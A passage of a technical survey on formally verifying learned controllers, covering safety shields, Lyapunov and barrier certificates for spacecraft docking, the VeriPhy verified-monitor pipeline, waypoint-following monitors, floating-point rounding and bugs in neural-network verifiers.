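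The last row of the table conflicts with Könighofer and colleagues' advice to credit the action the shield carried out. In the docking tasks, PPO agents trained this way almost never docked. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that the shield kept them from exploring alternatives near the limits. On a pendulum, the same arrangement worked well with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that can learn from actions its current policy did not choose. With PPO, the pendulum fell after an average of 65 steps once the shield was off. Whether the advice works may therefore depend on the learning algorithm. The docking results can't confirm this, since soft actor-critic rarely docked under any arrangement, probably because the rewards had been tuned for PPO.

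*Learning When to Act* (2026) tested a shield on a cart balancing a pole and on a quadrotor, using a controller that chooses both its command and how long to wait before the next one. Without the shield and its penalty, the average wait fell from 0.31 to 0.17 s on the cart and from 0.28 to 0.22 s on the quadrotor. The size of the state, a measure of how far the machine strays from its target, doubled on the cart and tripled on the quadrotor. The shield and penalty therefore help while they are in place, but the experiment doesn't show whether an agent trained with them can do without them. The result is compatible with the docking results, where agents with neither a shield nor a penalty also did badly.

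A designer who wants to remove the shield therefore needs separate evidence about the policy. The proof for the aircraft networks relied on a control envelope that people had already worked out by hand. A certificate is a function of the state that can replace the envelope, and a program can search for it.

### Two certificates checked by hand

Suppose a spacecraft is x metres from its target on a straight line, and its controller halves the distance every second, so the distance one second later is x⁺ = x/2.

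A Lyapunov function V shows that the spacecraft approaches the target. It is continuous and meets two conditions in a region that the spacecraft never leaves:

- V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else.
- V(x⁺) < V(x) everywhere except at the target.

The distance itself, V(x) = |x|, satisfies both, because |x|/2 < |x| unless x = 0.

A barrier function B shows that the spacecraft never reaches an unsafe state. Suppose it starts within 4 m of the target and must never be 5 m or more away. The conditions are:

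- B ≤ 0 in every starting state.
- B > 0 in every unsafe state.
- If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x⁺) ≤ 0.

The function B(x) = |x| − 4 satisfies all three conditions. The polynomials that Zhu and colleagues' solver found for their short programs were also barrier functions. A barrier function doesn't require the controller to make progress toward the target. A controller that overshoots by the full distance each time, so that x⁺ = −x, satisfies the barrier conditions with the same B but never gets closer to the target.

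In continuous time, the conditions are on rates of change. If x′ = −3x, then V = x² changes at the rate 2x · (−3x) = −6x², which is negative away from the target. Barrier functions for continuous time usually have the opposite sign, with h ≥ 0 in the safe set. In that set they must satisfy h′ ≥ −αh for some positive α, so h may fall, but not below zero. If h = 16 − x², then h′ = 6x², which is never negative, so the condition holds.

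A continuous-time proof does not automatically apply to a computer that acts in steps. If the computer sets the velocity to −3x once a second and holds it, the spacecraft moves from x to x − 3x = −2x, so each second it ends up on the opposite side of x = 0 and twice as far away. A discrete-time proof doesn't cover the movement between steps.

### Letting a network propose the certificate

For the docking task, nobody has a ready-made formula that suits a trained controller. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, therefore train a second network to serve as V. Their certificate combines the two ideas and guarantees that the deputy reaches a goal while avoiding unsafe states:

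- V ≤ β in every starting state.
- V ≥ α in every unsafe state, where α > β.
- If V ≤ β outside the goal, then V falls by at least ε in the next step.

Suppose the goal in the one-dimensional example is to come within 0.5 m. Then V = |x| works with β = 4, α = 5 and ε = 0.25. Since V starts at 4 or less and can't fall below 0, the spacecraft reaches the goal within 4/0.25 = 16 steps, though it actually takes three.

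This V is already a small network with two ReLU units, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For docking, Mandal and colleagues use certificate networks with two hidden layers of 30 neurons and controllers with two of 20. They find the weights in a loop:

1. PPO trains an initial controller on the docking task.
2. Further training adjusts the controller and the certificate together until no sampled state violates the conditions.
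3. The network verifier Marabou searches all states for a violation.
4. If Marabou finds one, the program adds sample points near it to the training data and returns to step 2. Otherwise the proof is complete.

Step 2 trains the controller to satisfy the certificate without using the original reward, so the verified controller is no longer the one that reinforcement learning produced.

Two additions make the search easier. One is to fix V by hand inside the goal and in the unsafe region, so that the second condition holds automatically and the network only has to learn V for the states in between. The other is to chain several certificates. The first controller takes the deputy from a small region to the goal, the next takes it from a larger region into the states where the first certificate applies, and so on. A simple program switches from one controller to the next.

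### Docking from eleven metres

Mandal and colleagues changed the benchmark to make the proof feasible. They shortened the starting distance in training from 150 m to 5 m and cut the hidden layers from 256 neurons to 20. They removed the speed and the speed limit from the network's inputs because both are nonlinear functions of the state. They also changed the reward to discourage spiral approaches. The verifier accepts only linear conditions, so it checks a slightly stricter, piecewise-linear speed limit.

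Before attempting proofs, they trained controllers of several sizes and simulated each 4,000 times. All but the smallest docked in at least 99% of runs, but their safety varied erratically. A network with two layers of 16 neurons was safe in 30% of runs, one with 32 neurons per layer in 5%, and one with 64 per layer in all runs.

For the proofs, the deputy starts at rest in a square around the chief, must stay within a square 1 m larger on each side, and must reach a central square 0.7 m wide. Mandal and colleagues ran the loop five times for each certificate, with a limit of 12 hours per run.

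| Start within | Certificates in the chain | Fastest total time | Successful runs for the last certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±2 m | 1 | 1.2 h | 5 of 5 |
| ±3 m | 1 | 1.0 h | 2 of 5 |
| ±4 m or ±5 m | 1 | none finished | 0 of 5 |
| ±5 m | 2 | 1.8 h | 5 of 5 |
| ±7 m | 3 | 2.5 h | 5 of 5 |
| ±9 m | 4 | 3.6 h | 5 of 5 |
| ±11 m | 5 | 5.7 h | 5 of 5 |

Without the hand-fixed values, only one run succeeded, for starting positions within ±1 m. The total times include only the fastest run at each stage, so an engineer who runs the loop once per stage will probably wait longer.

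The proof covers a small part of the original task. The corners of the largest starting square are 15.6 m from the chief, so the whole square lies inside the 20 m zone where Hamilton and colleagues already count a slow-moving deputy as docked. The two studies cover different stages of the approach, and the certificate does not apply to any of the agents in the earlier study.

The guarantee applies to discrete time and has no limit on duration, but it ends once the deputy reaches the goal. It also ensures that the deputy eventually docks, but the bound on how long this takes is weak in practice. The theorem bounds the number of steps by (β − ψ)/ε, where ψ is the lowest value of V. In the experiments β is 1, ε is 10⁻⁷ and V is −10 in the goal, so the bound is at least 110 million steps, or about three and a half years at one step per second. Training aimed for V to decrease by 10⁻⁴ per step,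 but the proof requires a decrease of only 10⁻⁷. In the simulations, all but the smallest controllers docked in 50 to 390 steps on average.

Two other proof attempts failed. In the first, the researchers looked for a property, such as a shrinking distance, that they could prove over a few consecutive steps. The verifier kept finding counterexamples near the coordinate axes, where the deputy makes complicated manoeuvres before docking. In the second, they divided the states into cells and drew an arrow wherever the deputy could move from one cell to another. If the arrows form no loops and never lead outside the region, the deputy must dock. But states where the deputy moves slowly near the chief created loops even with very small cells, including in cases where the deputy does dock.

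Kresse and colleagues later certified docking controllers with a different method, by repairing the decisions that caused a failed proof.

### Newer tools for certificates and reachable sets

Three newer papers address the amount of computation needed to check a network in a control loop. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) shows how to state control problems for a verifier that runs on graphics processors. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) checks barrier functions with larger networks. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) computes the states the system can reach instead of using a certificate.

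| Work | Time | Duration covered | State variables | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandal and colleagues | discrete | unlimited, until the goal | 4 | controller 20 + 20, certificate 30 + 30 |
| Vertovec and colleagues | continuous | unlimited | up to 4 | certificate up to 128 + 256 + 128 |
| Li and colleagues | both | unlimited for certificates, fixed for reachable sets | 1 or 2 in the worked examples | any built from supported operations |
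| Akinwande and colleagues | discrete | fixed number of steps | no fixed limit | fully connected ReLU controllers |

The first two methods in this group, Li's and Vertovec's, use linear bound propagation. The verifier encloses each nonlinear operation between two straight lines and combines these lines into a linear bound on the whole expression. In the one-dimensional example, it has to show that |x| − |x/2| is at least 0.25 outside the goal. For distances from 0.5 to 4 m, |x| is at least 0.5 and |x/2| is at most 2, so a verifier that kept only the range of each term could prove only that the difference is at least −1.5. Linear bounds preserve the dependence of both terms on the same x, so the difference is exactly 0.5x, which is at least 0.25.

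Over the whole range from −4 to 4 m, x can be negative or positive, and the verifier's bound is too loose to prove anything. The verifier then splits the range and tries again on each part. Li and colleagues report that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of such parts at once.

The verifier works on boxes, but the region where a Lyapunov function V is valid usually has a curved boundary. Trying to prove that V decreases throughout the box might fail in a corner outside that region. Li and colleagues therefore check that every state in the box meets one of two conditions. Either V(x) ≥ ρ, so the state is outside the certified region, or the next state is still in the box and V has shrunk by at least a fixed fraction κ. Every run that starts in the certified region then stays there and converges. If κ is 0.1, V falls below 1% of its initial value within 44 steps, which is a much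 more useful bound than the one for docking.

The method can also account for disturbances. If the controller halves the distance at each step but a disturbance adds an error of up to 0.1 m, then |x⁺| ≤ |x|/2 + 0.1. A spacecraft that starts within 4 m stays within 4 m, and its distance shrinks towards 0.2 m or less, though not necessarily to zero.

Because the bounds are differentiable, training can improve them directly, much as Chaudhury and colleagues penalised overly large boxes. Li and colleagues report that, for a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, a controller trained this way took a fifth as long to verify as one trained only on counterexamples.

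Vertovec and colleagues extend linear bounds to a network's gradient, because the continuous-time barrier condition requires them. Their largest certificate, with hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, took 145 seconds to verify on an ordinary graphics card. The general-purpose solver dReal ran out of time on the same problem and took more than 300 times as long as the new method on two smaller ones. A smaller certificate, with two layers of 64 neurons, took 36 minutes and three million regions, so network size isn't the only source of difficulty. The largest system they tested was a cart balancing a pole, with four state variables.

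For machines with a control input, these proofs show only that a safe action exists in every certified state. Suppose the spacecraft on the line can choose any velocity between −1 and 1 m/s. The function h = 16 − x² passes the test because the spacecraft can always fly towards the target. It would still pass if the learned policy always steered the spacecraft outwards. Such a certificate can be used to build a shield, which blocks actions that violate the barrier condition, but it doesn't show that the policy is safe without the shield.

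Forward reachability analysis starts from the initial states and computes where the controller's own choices could take the system after each step. Approximation errors accumulate from step to step, which is why the tools that Teuber and colleagues tried on cruise control proved so little. Akinwande and colleagues also work backwards from the goal and the unsafe states, so neither analysis has to cover the entire run.

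If the spacecraft starts within 4 m of the target and each step adds an error of up to 0.1 m, it could be up to 2.1 m away after one step, 1.15 m after two, 0.675 m after three and 0.4375 m after four. A forward analysis therefore needs four steps to prove that it comes within 0.5 m. A backward analysis starts from the goal. The spacecraft is certain to be in the goal after one step if |x|/2 + 0.1 ≤ 0.5, which means it is within 0.8 m, and after two steps if it is within 1.4 m. Two forward steps and two backward steps therefore complete the proof, because the first two bring the spacecraft within 1.15 m, which is less than 1.4 m.

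The backward analysis must include only states that are certain to reach the goal whatever the errors, but for unsafe states it must include every state that might reach them. If the goal in the example were an unsafe region instead, the analysis would have to include every distance up to 1.2 m, because an error of 0.1 m in the wrong direction could bring the spacecraft from 1.2 m to 0.5 m.

Akinwande and colleagues report that their algorithms clearly outperform earlier ones on a set of benchmarks. Their guarantee covers a fixed number of steps, which can be enough for docking because the manoeuvre ends. A cruise controller has no end point, so it also needs an invariant or a certificate.

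## Ground robots: from a proved formula to running code

Mandal and colleagues proved their docking certificates for a network that computes with exact real numbers and always receives the exact state. KeYmaera X derives monitors under the same assumptions. Code on a real machine works with rounded numbers and late sensor readings, and its commands take time to have an effect.

For example, suppose the code for the train that must stop by 100 m stores speeds in millimetres per second as 32-bit integers, which cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. At 50 m/s the square of the speed is 2,500,000,000, which on most processors wraps round to −1,794,967,296. With a braking rate of 2 m/s², the code then computes a stopping distance of −449 m instead of 625 m, and the monitor lets the train accelerate.

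Delays cause errors even if the arithmetic is right. At 10 m/s, a position reading that is 0.3 s old is 3 m behind the train. The monitor permits acceleration at a reading of 59.25 m, but the train is already at 62.25 m and would overrun by 3 m. If the brakes also take half a second to engage, the train rolls another 5.5 m at 11 m/s. People can also make mistakes when they rewrite the monitor by hand in another language, as in the experiments with several candidate models.

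### VeriPhy, link by link

Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, built a pipeline that turns a proved dL model into machine code and proves that each step preserves safety. Their example is a slow robot in a corridor, at distance d from the nearest obstacle:

```
Init:   d ≥ 0, V ≥ 0, T ≥ 0
Ctrl:   (?(d ≥ TV); v := *; ?(0 ≤ v ≤ V))  ∪  (v := 0)
Plant:  t := 0; {d′ = −v, t′ = 1  &  t ≤ T}
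Safe:   d ≥ 0
```

The robot may drive at any speed up to V if it cannot reach the obstacle within one control cycle. Otherwise it must stop, which in this model happens instantly.

| Link | What the proof establishes | Prover |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Every run of the model is safe | KeYmaera X |
| Sandbox | The monitors and the fallback keep the robot safe, whatever the untrusted controller proposes | KeYmaera X, with a second check by a checker verified in Isabelle/HOL |
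| Machine numbers | A formula that is true in interval arithmetic is true for real numbers | Isabelle/HOL |
| Program | The program does only what the sandbox allows | HOL4 |
| Machine code | The compiled code behaves like the program | HOL4 |

The sandbox is a hybrid program that runs the untrusted controller, checks its choice, applies the fallback if necessary, and then checks the next sensor readings. ModelPlex derives both monitors. The controller monitor requires either v⁺ = 0, or d ≥ TV and a new speed between 0 and V. The model monitor requires

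`0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ T  and  d⁺ ≥ v(T − t⁺)`

This is much looser than an exact prediction. If V is 25 cm/s and T is 0.22 s, a robot that starts a cycle 50 cm from a wall at full speed should be 45 cm away after 0.2 s. The monitor accepts any reading of at least 0.5 cm, because from there the robot still cannot hit the wall before its next decision. Small sensor errors therefore cause no false alarms. But the monitor has no upper limit on d⁺, so it also accepts a reading of 200 cm from a sensor that has missed the wall.

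KeYmaera X cannot reason about machine arithmetic, so the next stages use Isabelle/HOL and HOL4, two general-purpose theorem provers. KeYmaera X exports its proof, which has about 200,000 steps for the sandboxes in the paper. Bohrer and colleagues wrote a checker for these proofs and verified in Isabelle/HOL that it accepts only proofs of true dL formulas, provided that the arithmetic facts in the proofs are true. Running the checker inside Isabelle/HOL would take days, so they compiled it. The compiled checker took 6.5 seconds to check the proof for the corridor robot. With this check, an error in the core of KeYmaera X would produce a false theorem only if the core of Isabelle/HOL also failed.

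The sandbox then gets a second interpretation, in which every value is an interval between two 32-bit integers. A comparison of two intervals can be true, false or unknown. The robot measures distance in micrometres, so TV is 55,000. If d lies between 54,900 and 55,100, the test d ≥ TV is unknown, and the sandbox applies the fallback. A result too large for 32 bits becomes infinity instead of wrapping around, which prevents the train's negative stopping distance.

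The last two links use CakeML, a programming language whose compiler has a full correctness proof. The program calls six external functions, for instance to read the sensors and move the motors, and about 150 lines of HOL4 specify what these functions must do. The resulting theorem allows four outcomes: the program does not start because Init is false, it runs safely until someone stops it, it leaves the loop because the model monitor has failed, or it runs out of memory and exits.

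### What VeriPhy still takes on trust

Bohrer and colleagues list what their proofs do not cover. They assume that the cores of HOL4 and Isabelle/HOL, about 12,000 lines together, are sound, as is the solver that decides the arithmetic facts. They also assume that the untrusted controller cannot overwrite the sandbox's memory. A person translated definitions from Isabelle/HOL to HOL4 by hand, and the parser that reads the exported proof is unverified.

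The drivers matter most in practice. The program stores each sensor reading as an exact number, so the theorem assumes perfect sensors. The intervals could also represent sensor error. The robot's distance sensor is off by up to 3 cm, or 30,000 of the units in which the code computes. The proof covers only the arithmetic error, which is far smaller, and the researchers handled the sensor error with a safety margin outside the proof.

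They treated the brakes the same way. The robot rolls about 2.5 cm before it stops from full speed, so they built this margin into the sensed distance to make the robot resemble the model. Timing is part of the proof, since a cycle longer than T violates the model monitor. A cycle took 180 to 220 milliseconds, mostly because the distance sensor had only a Python driver. The program also frees unused memory after every cycle, which makes its running time more predictable.

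### The robot tests

The robot was a GoPiGo3, a small educational kit built around a Raspberry Pi computer. Its laser sensor detects about 94% of obstacles. In each test it started 75 cm from an obstacle and drove towards it at 10, 15, 20 or 25 cm/s. The tests used two hand-written controllers. One stopped in time by itself, and the other was deliberately faulty and jumped to full speed near the obstacle. VeriPhy treats any controller as untrusted, so a learned policy could take their place, but nobody trained one for these tests.

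When the faulty controller misbehaved, the fallback took over about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm away. The robot also stopped in time when the obstacle moved towards it, and followed one that moved away. In simulation, small sensor disturbances raised no alarm, while large ones and a malicious obstacle triggered the model monitor. According to the paper's text, the fallback kept the simulated robot safe even then, but the caption of its plot mentions collisions caused by the environment.

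The tests show that the compiled monitors are fast enough and not too cautious for such a robot. The paper doesn't give the number of runs or their total length, so the tests tell us little about how often the monitors would fail in long use.

### Following waypoints

Those failure rates are the most useful part of *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2019), which applied VeriPhy to a vehicle that accelerates and steers. The vehicle follows straight lines and arcs between waypoints and must reach each one at a permitted speed. Since no car follows an arc exactly, the model allows a deviation of up to ε on either side.

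The test for a new acceleration resembles the train's. Suppose the car is doing 10 m/s, may accelerate at 1 m/s² for one second, brakes at 2 m/s², and must be down to 5 m/s at the waypoint. It covers 10.5 m while accelerating and (11² − 5²)/4 = 24 m while braking, a total of 34.5 m. On a straight road, the formula adds ε to this total, so with ε = 1 m the waypoint must be at least 35.5 m away. On a curve with a radius of 10 m, the formula first multiplies the 34.5 m by (1 + 0.1)², because the inner edge of the band is shorter than the outer edge, and the required distance is about 42.7 m.

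The researchers proved two theorems in KeYmaera X. The safety theorem is that the car's speed is within the limits whenever the car is within ε of the waypoint. The liveness theorem is that if the car is moving and the waypoint is still ahead, the car can always reach the waypoint at a permitted speed. The liveness theorem rules out a model that is safe only because the car gets stuck. The proofs took 279 and 589 manual steps, but nobody has to repeat them for a vehicle with different brakes or a different tolerance.

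They tested the monitors in AirSim, a driving simulator whose physics they had not written. One course had medium turns, one had tight turns at low speed, and one, shaped like a clover leaf, had wide curves at high speed. They again used conventional controllers, a bang-bang controller that steers hard left or hard right and a proportional-derivative (PD) controller that steers in proportion to the error and its rate of change. Amateur human drivers served as a baseline. The tolerance was 1 m.

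| Course | Driver | Average speed | Controller monitor failed | Model monitor failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium turns | Bang-bang | 4.3 m/s | 0.5% | 36.8% |
| | PD, slowest | 6.3 m/s | 0.1% | 8.2% |
| | PD, fastest | 12.6 m/s | 0.2% | 14% |
| | Human | 9.9 m/s | 1.1% | 41.3% |
| Tight turns | Bang-bang | 3.8 m/s | 1.0% | 18.6% |
| | PD, slowest | 4.0 m/s | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| | PD, fastest | 4.7 m/s | 4.7% | 11% |
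| | Human | 9.7 m/s | 3.6% | 21.1% |
| Clover | Bang-bang | did not finish | | |
| | PD, all three | 29.5 m/s | 0.2% | 66% |
| | Human | 28.9 m/s | 0.3% | 48% |

The controller monitor rarely reported violations, so the envelope left these drivers enough freedom. The model monitor failed whenever the simulated car departed from the proved model, even with a metre of tolerance. With a careful controller, this happened in 4% to 8% of checks on the first two courses. On the clover course it happened in two-thirds of checks, and the theorem did not apply to those.

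The clover results contradict Bohrer and colleagues' conclusions that the guarantees apply most of the time and that well-tuned controllers came close to full compliance on every course. The paper reports no safety violations, but the proved safety condition concerns only the speed near a waypoint, so a car that misses the waypoint by two metres still satisfies it. It is also unclear how the cars kept up 29.5 m/s if the fallback braked after every failed check, as the design requires. As with any failed model-monitor check, detecting the deviation did not guarantee that the car could recover from it.

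### The same model and a real driving system

Autoware is open-source self-driving software that runs on real vehicles. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* compares Autoware's steering and speed controller with a slightly modified version of the waypoint model. The safety and liveness proofs had to be redone from scratch because recent releases of KeYmaera X lack some of the proof commands that the 2019 scripts use.

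The study ran 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo, each in a simple simulator and in one with a physics engine. It divided the recordings into overlapping stretches, each ending at a waypoint, and checked the model's conditions in every stretch. With tolerances of 0.2 m and 0.8 m/s, 6.8% of the stretches in the simple simulator and 11.5% in the physics-based one violated a condition along the way. A further 9% to 11% did not meet the initial condition. With a position tolerance of 0.05 m, the violations rose to 26.7% and 43.6%.

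One cause was acceleration, which reached 2.5 m/s² in the logs even though the experiment limited the controller's commands to 1 m/s² and the model allowed 1.5 m/s² to leave some room. In every stretch that met all the conditions, the vehicle reached its waypoint, as the theory predicts. However, the monitor was a hand-written script that analysed the recordings afterwards, so it never blocked an action. The analysis also leaves out tasks that failed without producing a log, 7 in the simple simulator and 19 in the other.

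### Monitors that use floating-point numbers

VeriPhy avoids floating-point numbers, which most control software uses. In *HELIX*, Zaliva, Zakowski and colleagues (2026) compile a robot's safety monitor into floating-point code and prove the compilation steps correct in the theorem prover Coq. Their monitor lets the robot proceed if its distance from an obstacle exceeds a quadratic function of its speed. For a stationary obstacle, the function equals the distance in the train's acceleration test.

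The compiled code cannot always agree with the exact formula, so it is only required to classify a situation as unsafe whenever the formula does. It may also classify a safe situation as unsafe, because then the robot merely stops unnecessarily. For speeds up to 20 m/s and coordinates up to 5 km, the computed bounds on the rounding error are 2 × 10⁻¹³ m for the quadratic function and 9.1 × 10⁻¹³ m for the distance. The code can therefore give a wrong answer only if the two sides of the comparison are within about a trillionth of a metre of each other.

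The chain is shorter than VeriPhy's at both ends. It starts from a formula whose safety other researchers had proved in KeYmaera X, and it stops at LLVM IR, an intermediate language that another compiler must turn into machine code. The formula's coefficients must also be computed beforehand with standard floating-point arithmetic, outside the verified chain.

Other recent tools cover parts of the process of getting from a proved formula to running code. CopilotVerifier, described in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026), proves that C code matches the monitor it was generated from, though its treatment of functions such as sine and cosine is limited. *Formally Proving Invariant Systemic Properties of Control Programs Using Ghost Code* (2025) first proves a control program correct for exact numbers, then adds explicit bounds on rounding errors.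 In *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (2026), an untrusted program turns a certificate about reachable states into a dL proof, which KeYmaera X checks like any other.

### Rounding inside a verified network

A short formula has few places where rounding can occur, but a neural network may have thousands, and the order of addition also affects the result. In 32-bit floating point, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216, so subtracting 16,777,216 from the sum gives 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1.

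Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give a single-unit example, the function x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use in place of a sigmoid. In exact arithmetic, the function never falls as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, its value is 0.9375 at 15 but 0.93749994 at about 15.000003. Because of this tiny drop, a proof that assumes the output never falls does not hold for the deployed network. Szász and colleagues built their networks to exploit differences of this kind.

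One remedy is to verify the network's C code with tools that model floating-point arithmetic. These tools have improved over the years, but they are not ready to certify a controller. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 programs with known answers, from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the right verdict for 11% of the programs, the wrong one for 3%, and none for the rest, so about one verdict in five was wrong.

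### Faulty verifiers and checked proofs

Verifiers that assume exact numbers also contain ordinary programming errors. These are hard to notice because there is usually no independent way to check a verifier's report that a network is safe. *SoundnessBench* (2024) solves this with networks whose known counterexamples are hidden so well that standard search methods miss them. Any verifier that declares such a network safe must be wrong. The benchmark exposed bugs in three well-established verifiers, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou 2023, and helped developers fix the one shared by α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that the organisers of this annual competition adopted a benchmark of the same kind.

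If the checker is correct, a separately checked proof guards against all bugs, including those a benchmark doesn't happen to trigger. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* describes the formally verified checker for Marabou's proofs as the first of its kind. The checker uses Imandra, a theorem prover that financial firms also use.

The result then has to be imported into the prover used for the rest of the safety argument. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) exports verified network properties to several provers, including Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. Imandra imports the property as an axiom, which it accepts without proof. If the verifier was wrong, the axiom is false, and a proof that depends on it does not establish safety. Importing the checked proofs instead is future work.

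*TorchLean* is designed to do more of the verification inside a single prover. It defines floating-point arithmetic in Lean and marks where a proof assumes that the hardware follows that definition. Its developers are still rebuilding the full α,β-CROWN method in Lean. A deployed network needs both a checkable proof and a bound on its rounding errors, because a proof about exact weights does not account for rounding.

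### Learned policies on real robots

A brief search of research preprints found no hardware trial since 2025 in which a policy trained by reinforcement learning ran behind a formally verified shield. The search did not cover company reports or the news, so such trials may exist.

The closest tests each lack one of three elements: a learned policy, a formally verified monitor or a real robot. VeriPhy's verified monitors ran on a real robot, but with hand-written controllers. The Turtlebot of Lu, Gosain and colleagues learned on real hardware, but no theorem prover had checked its shield. In 2019 Bohrer and colleagues wrote that they were transferring their waypoint monitors to a physical vehicle, but they did not mention a learned policy.

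*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) reports no safety violations in navigation and other tasks for learned policies used with a shield that can override their actions only in states where verification has failed. How often the shield intervenes depends on where the robot goes as well as on how much of the state space is certified. For example, if a robot spends 20% of its time in uncertified states and proposes unsafe actions 1% of that time, the shield overrides 0.2% of its actions. If it spends only 5% of its time there but proposes unsafe actions 10% of that time, the shield overrides 0.5%. In the paper's results, the indoor task had a smaller certified region than the outdoor one but needed fewer overrides.
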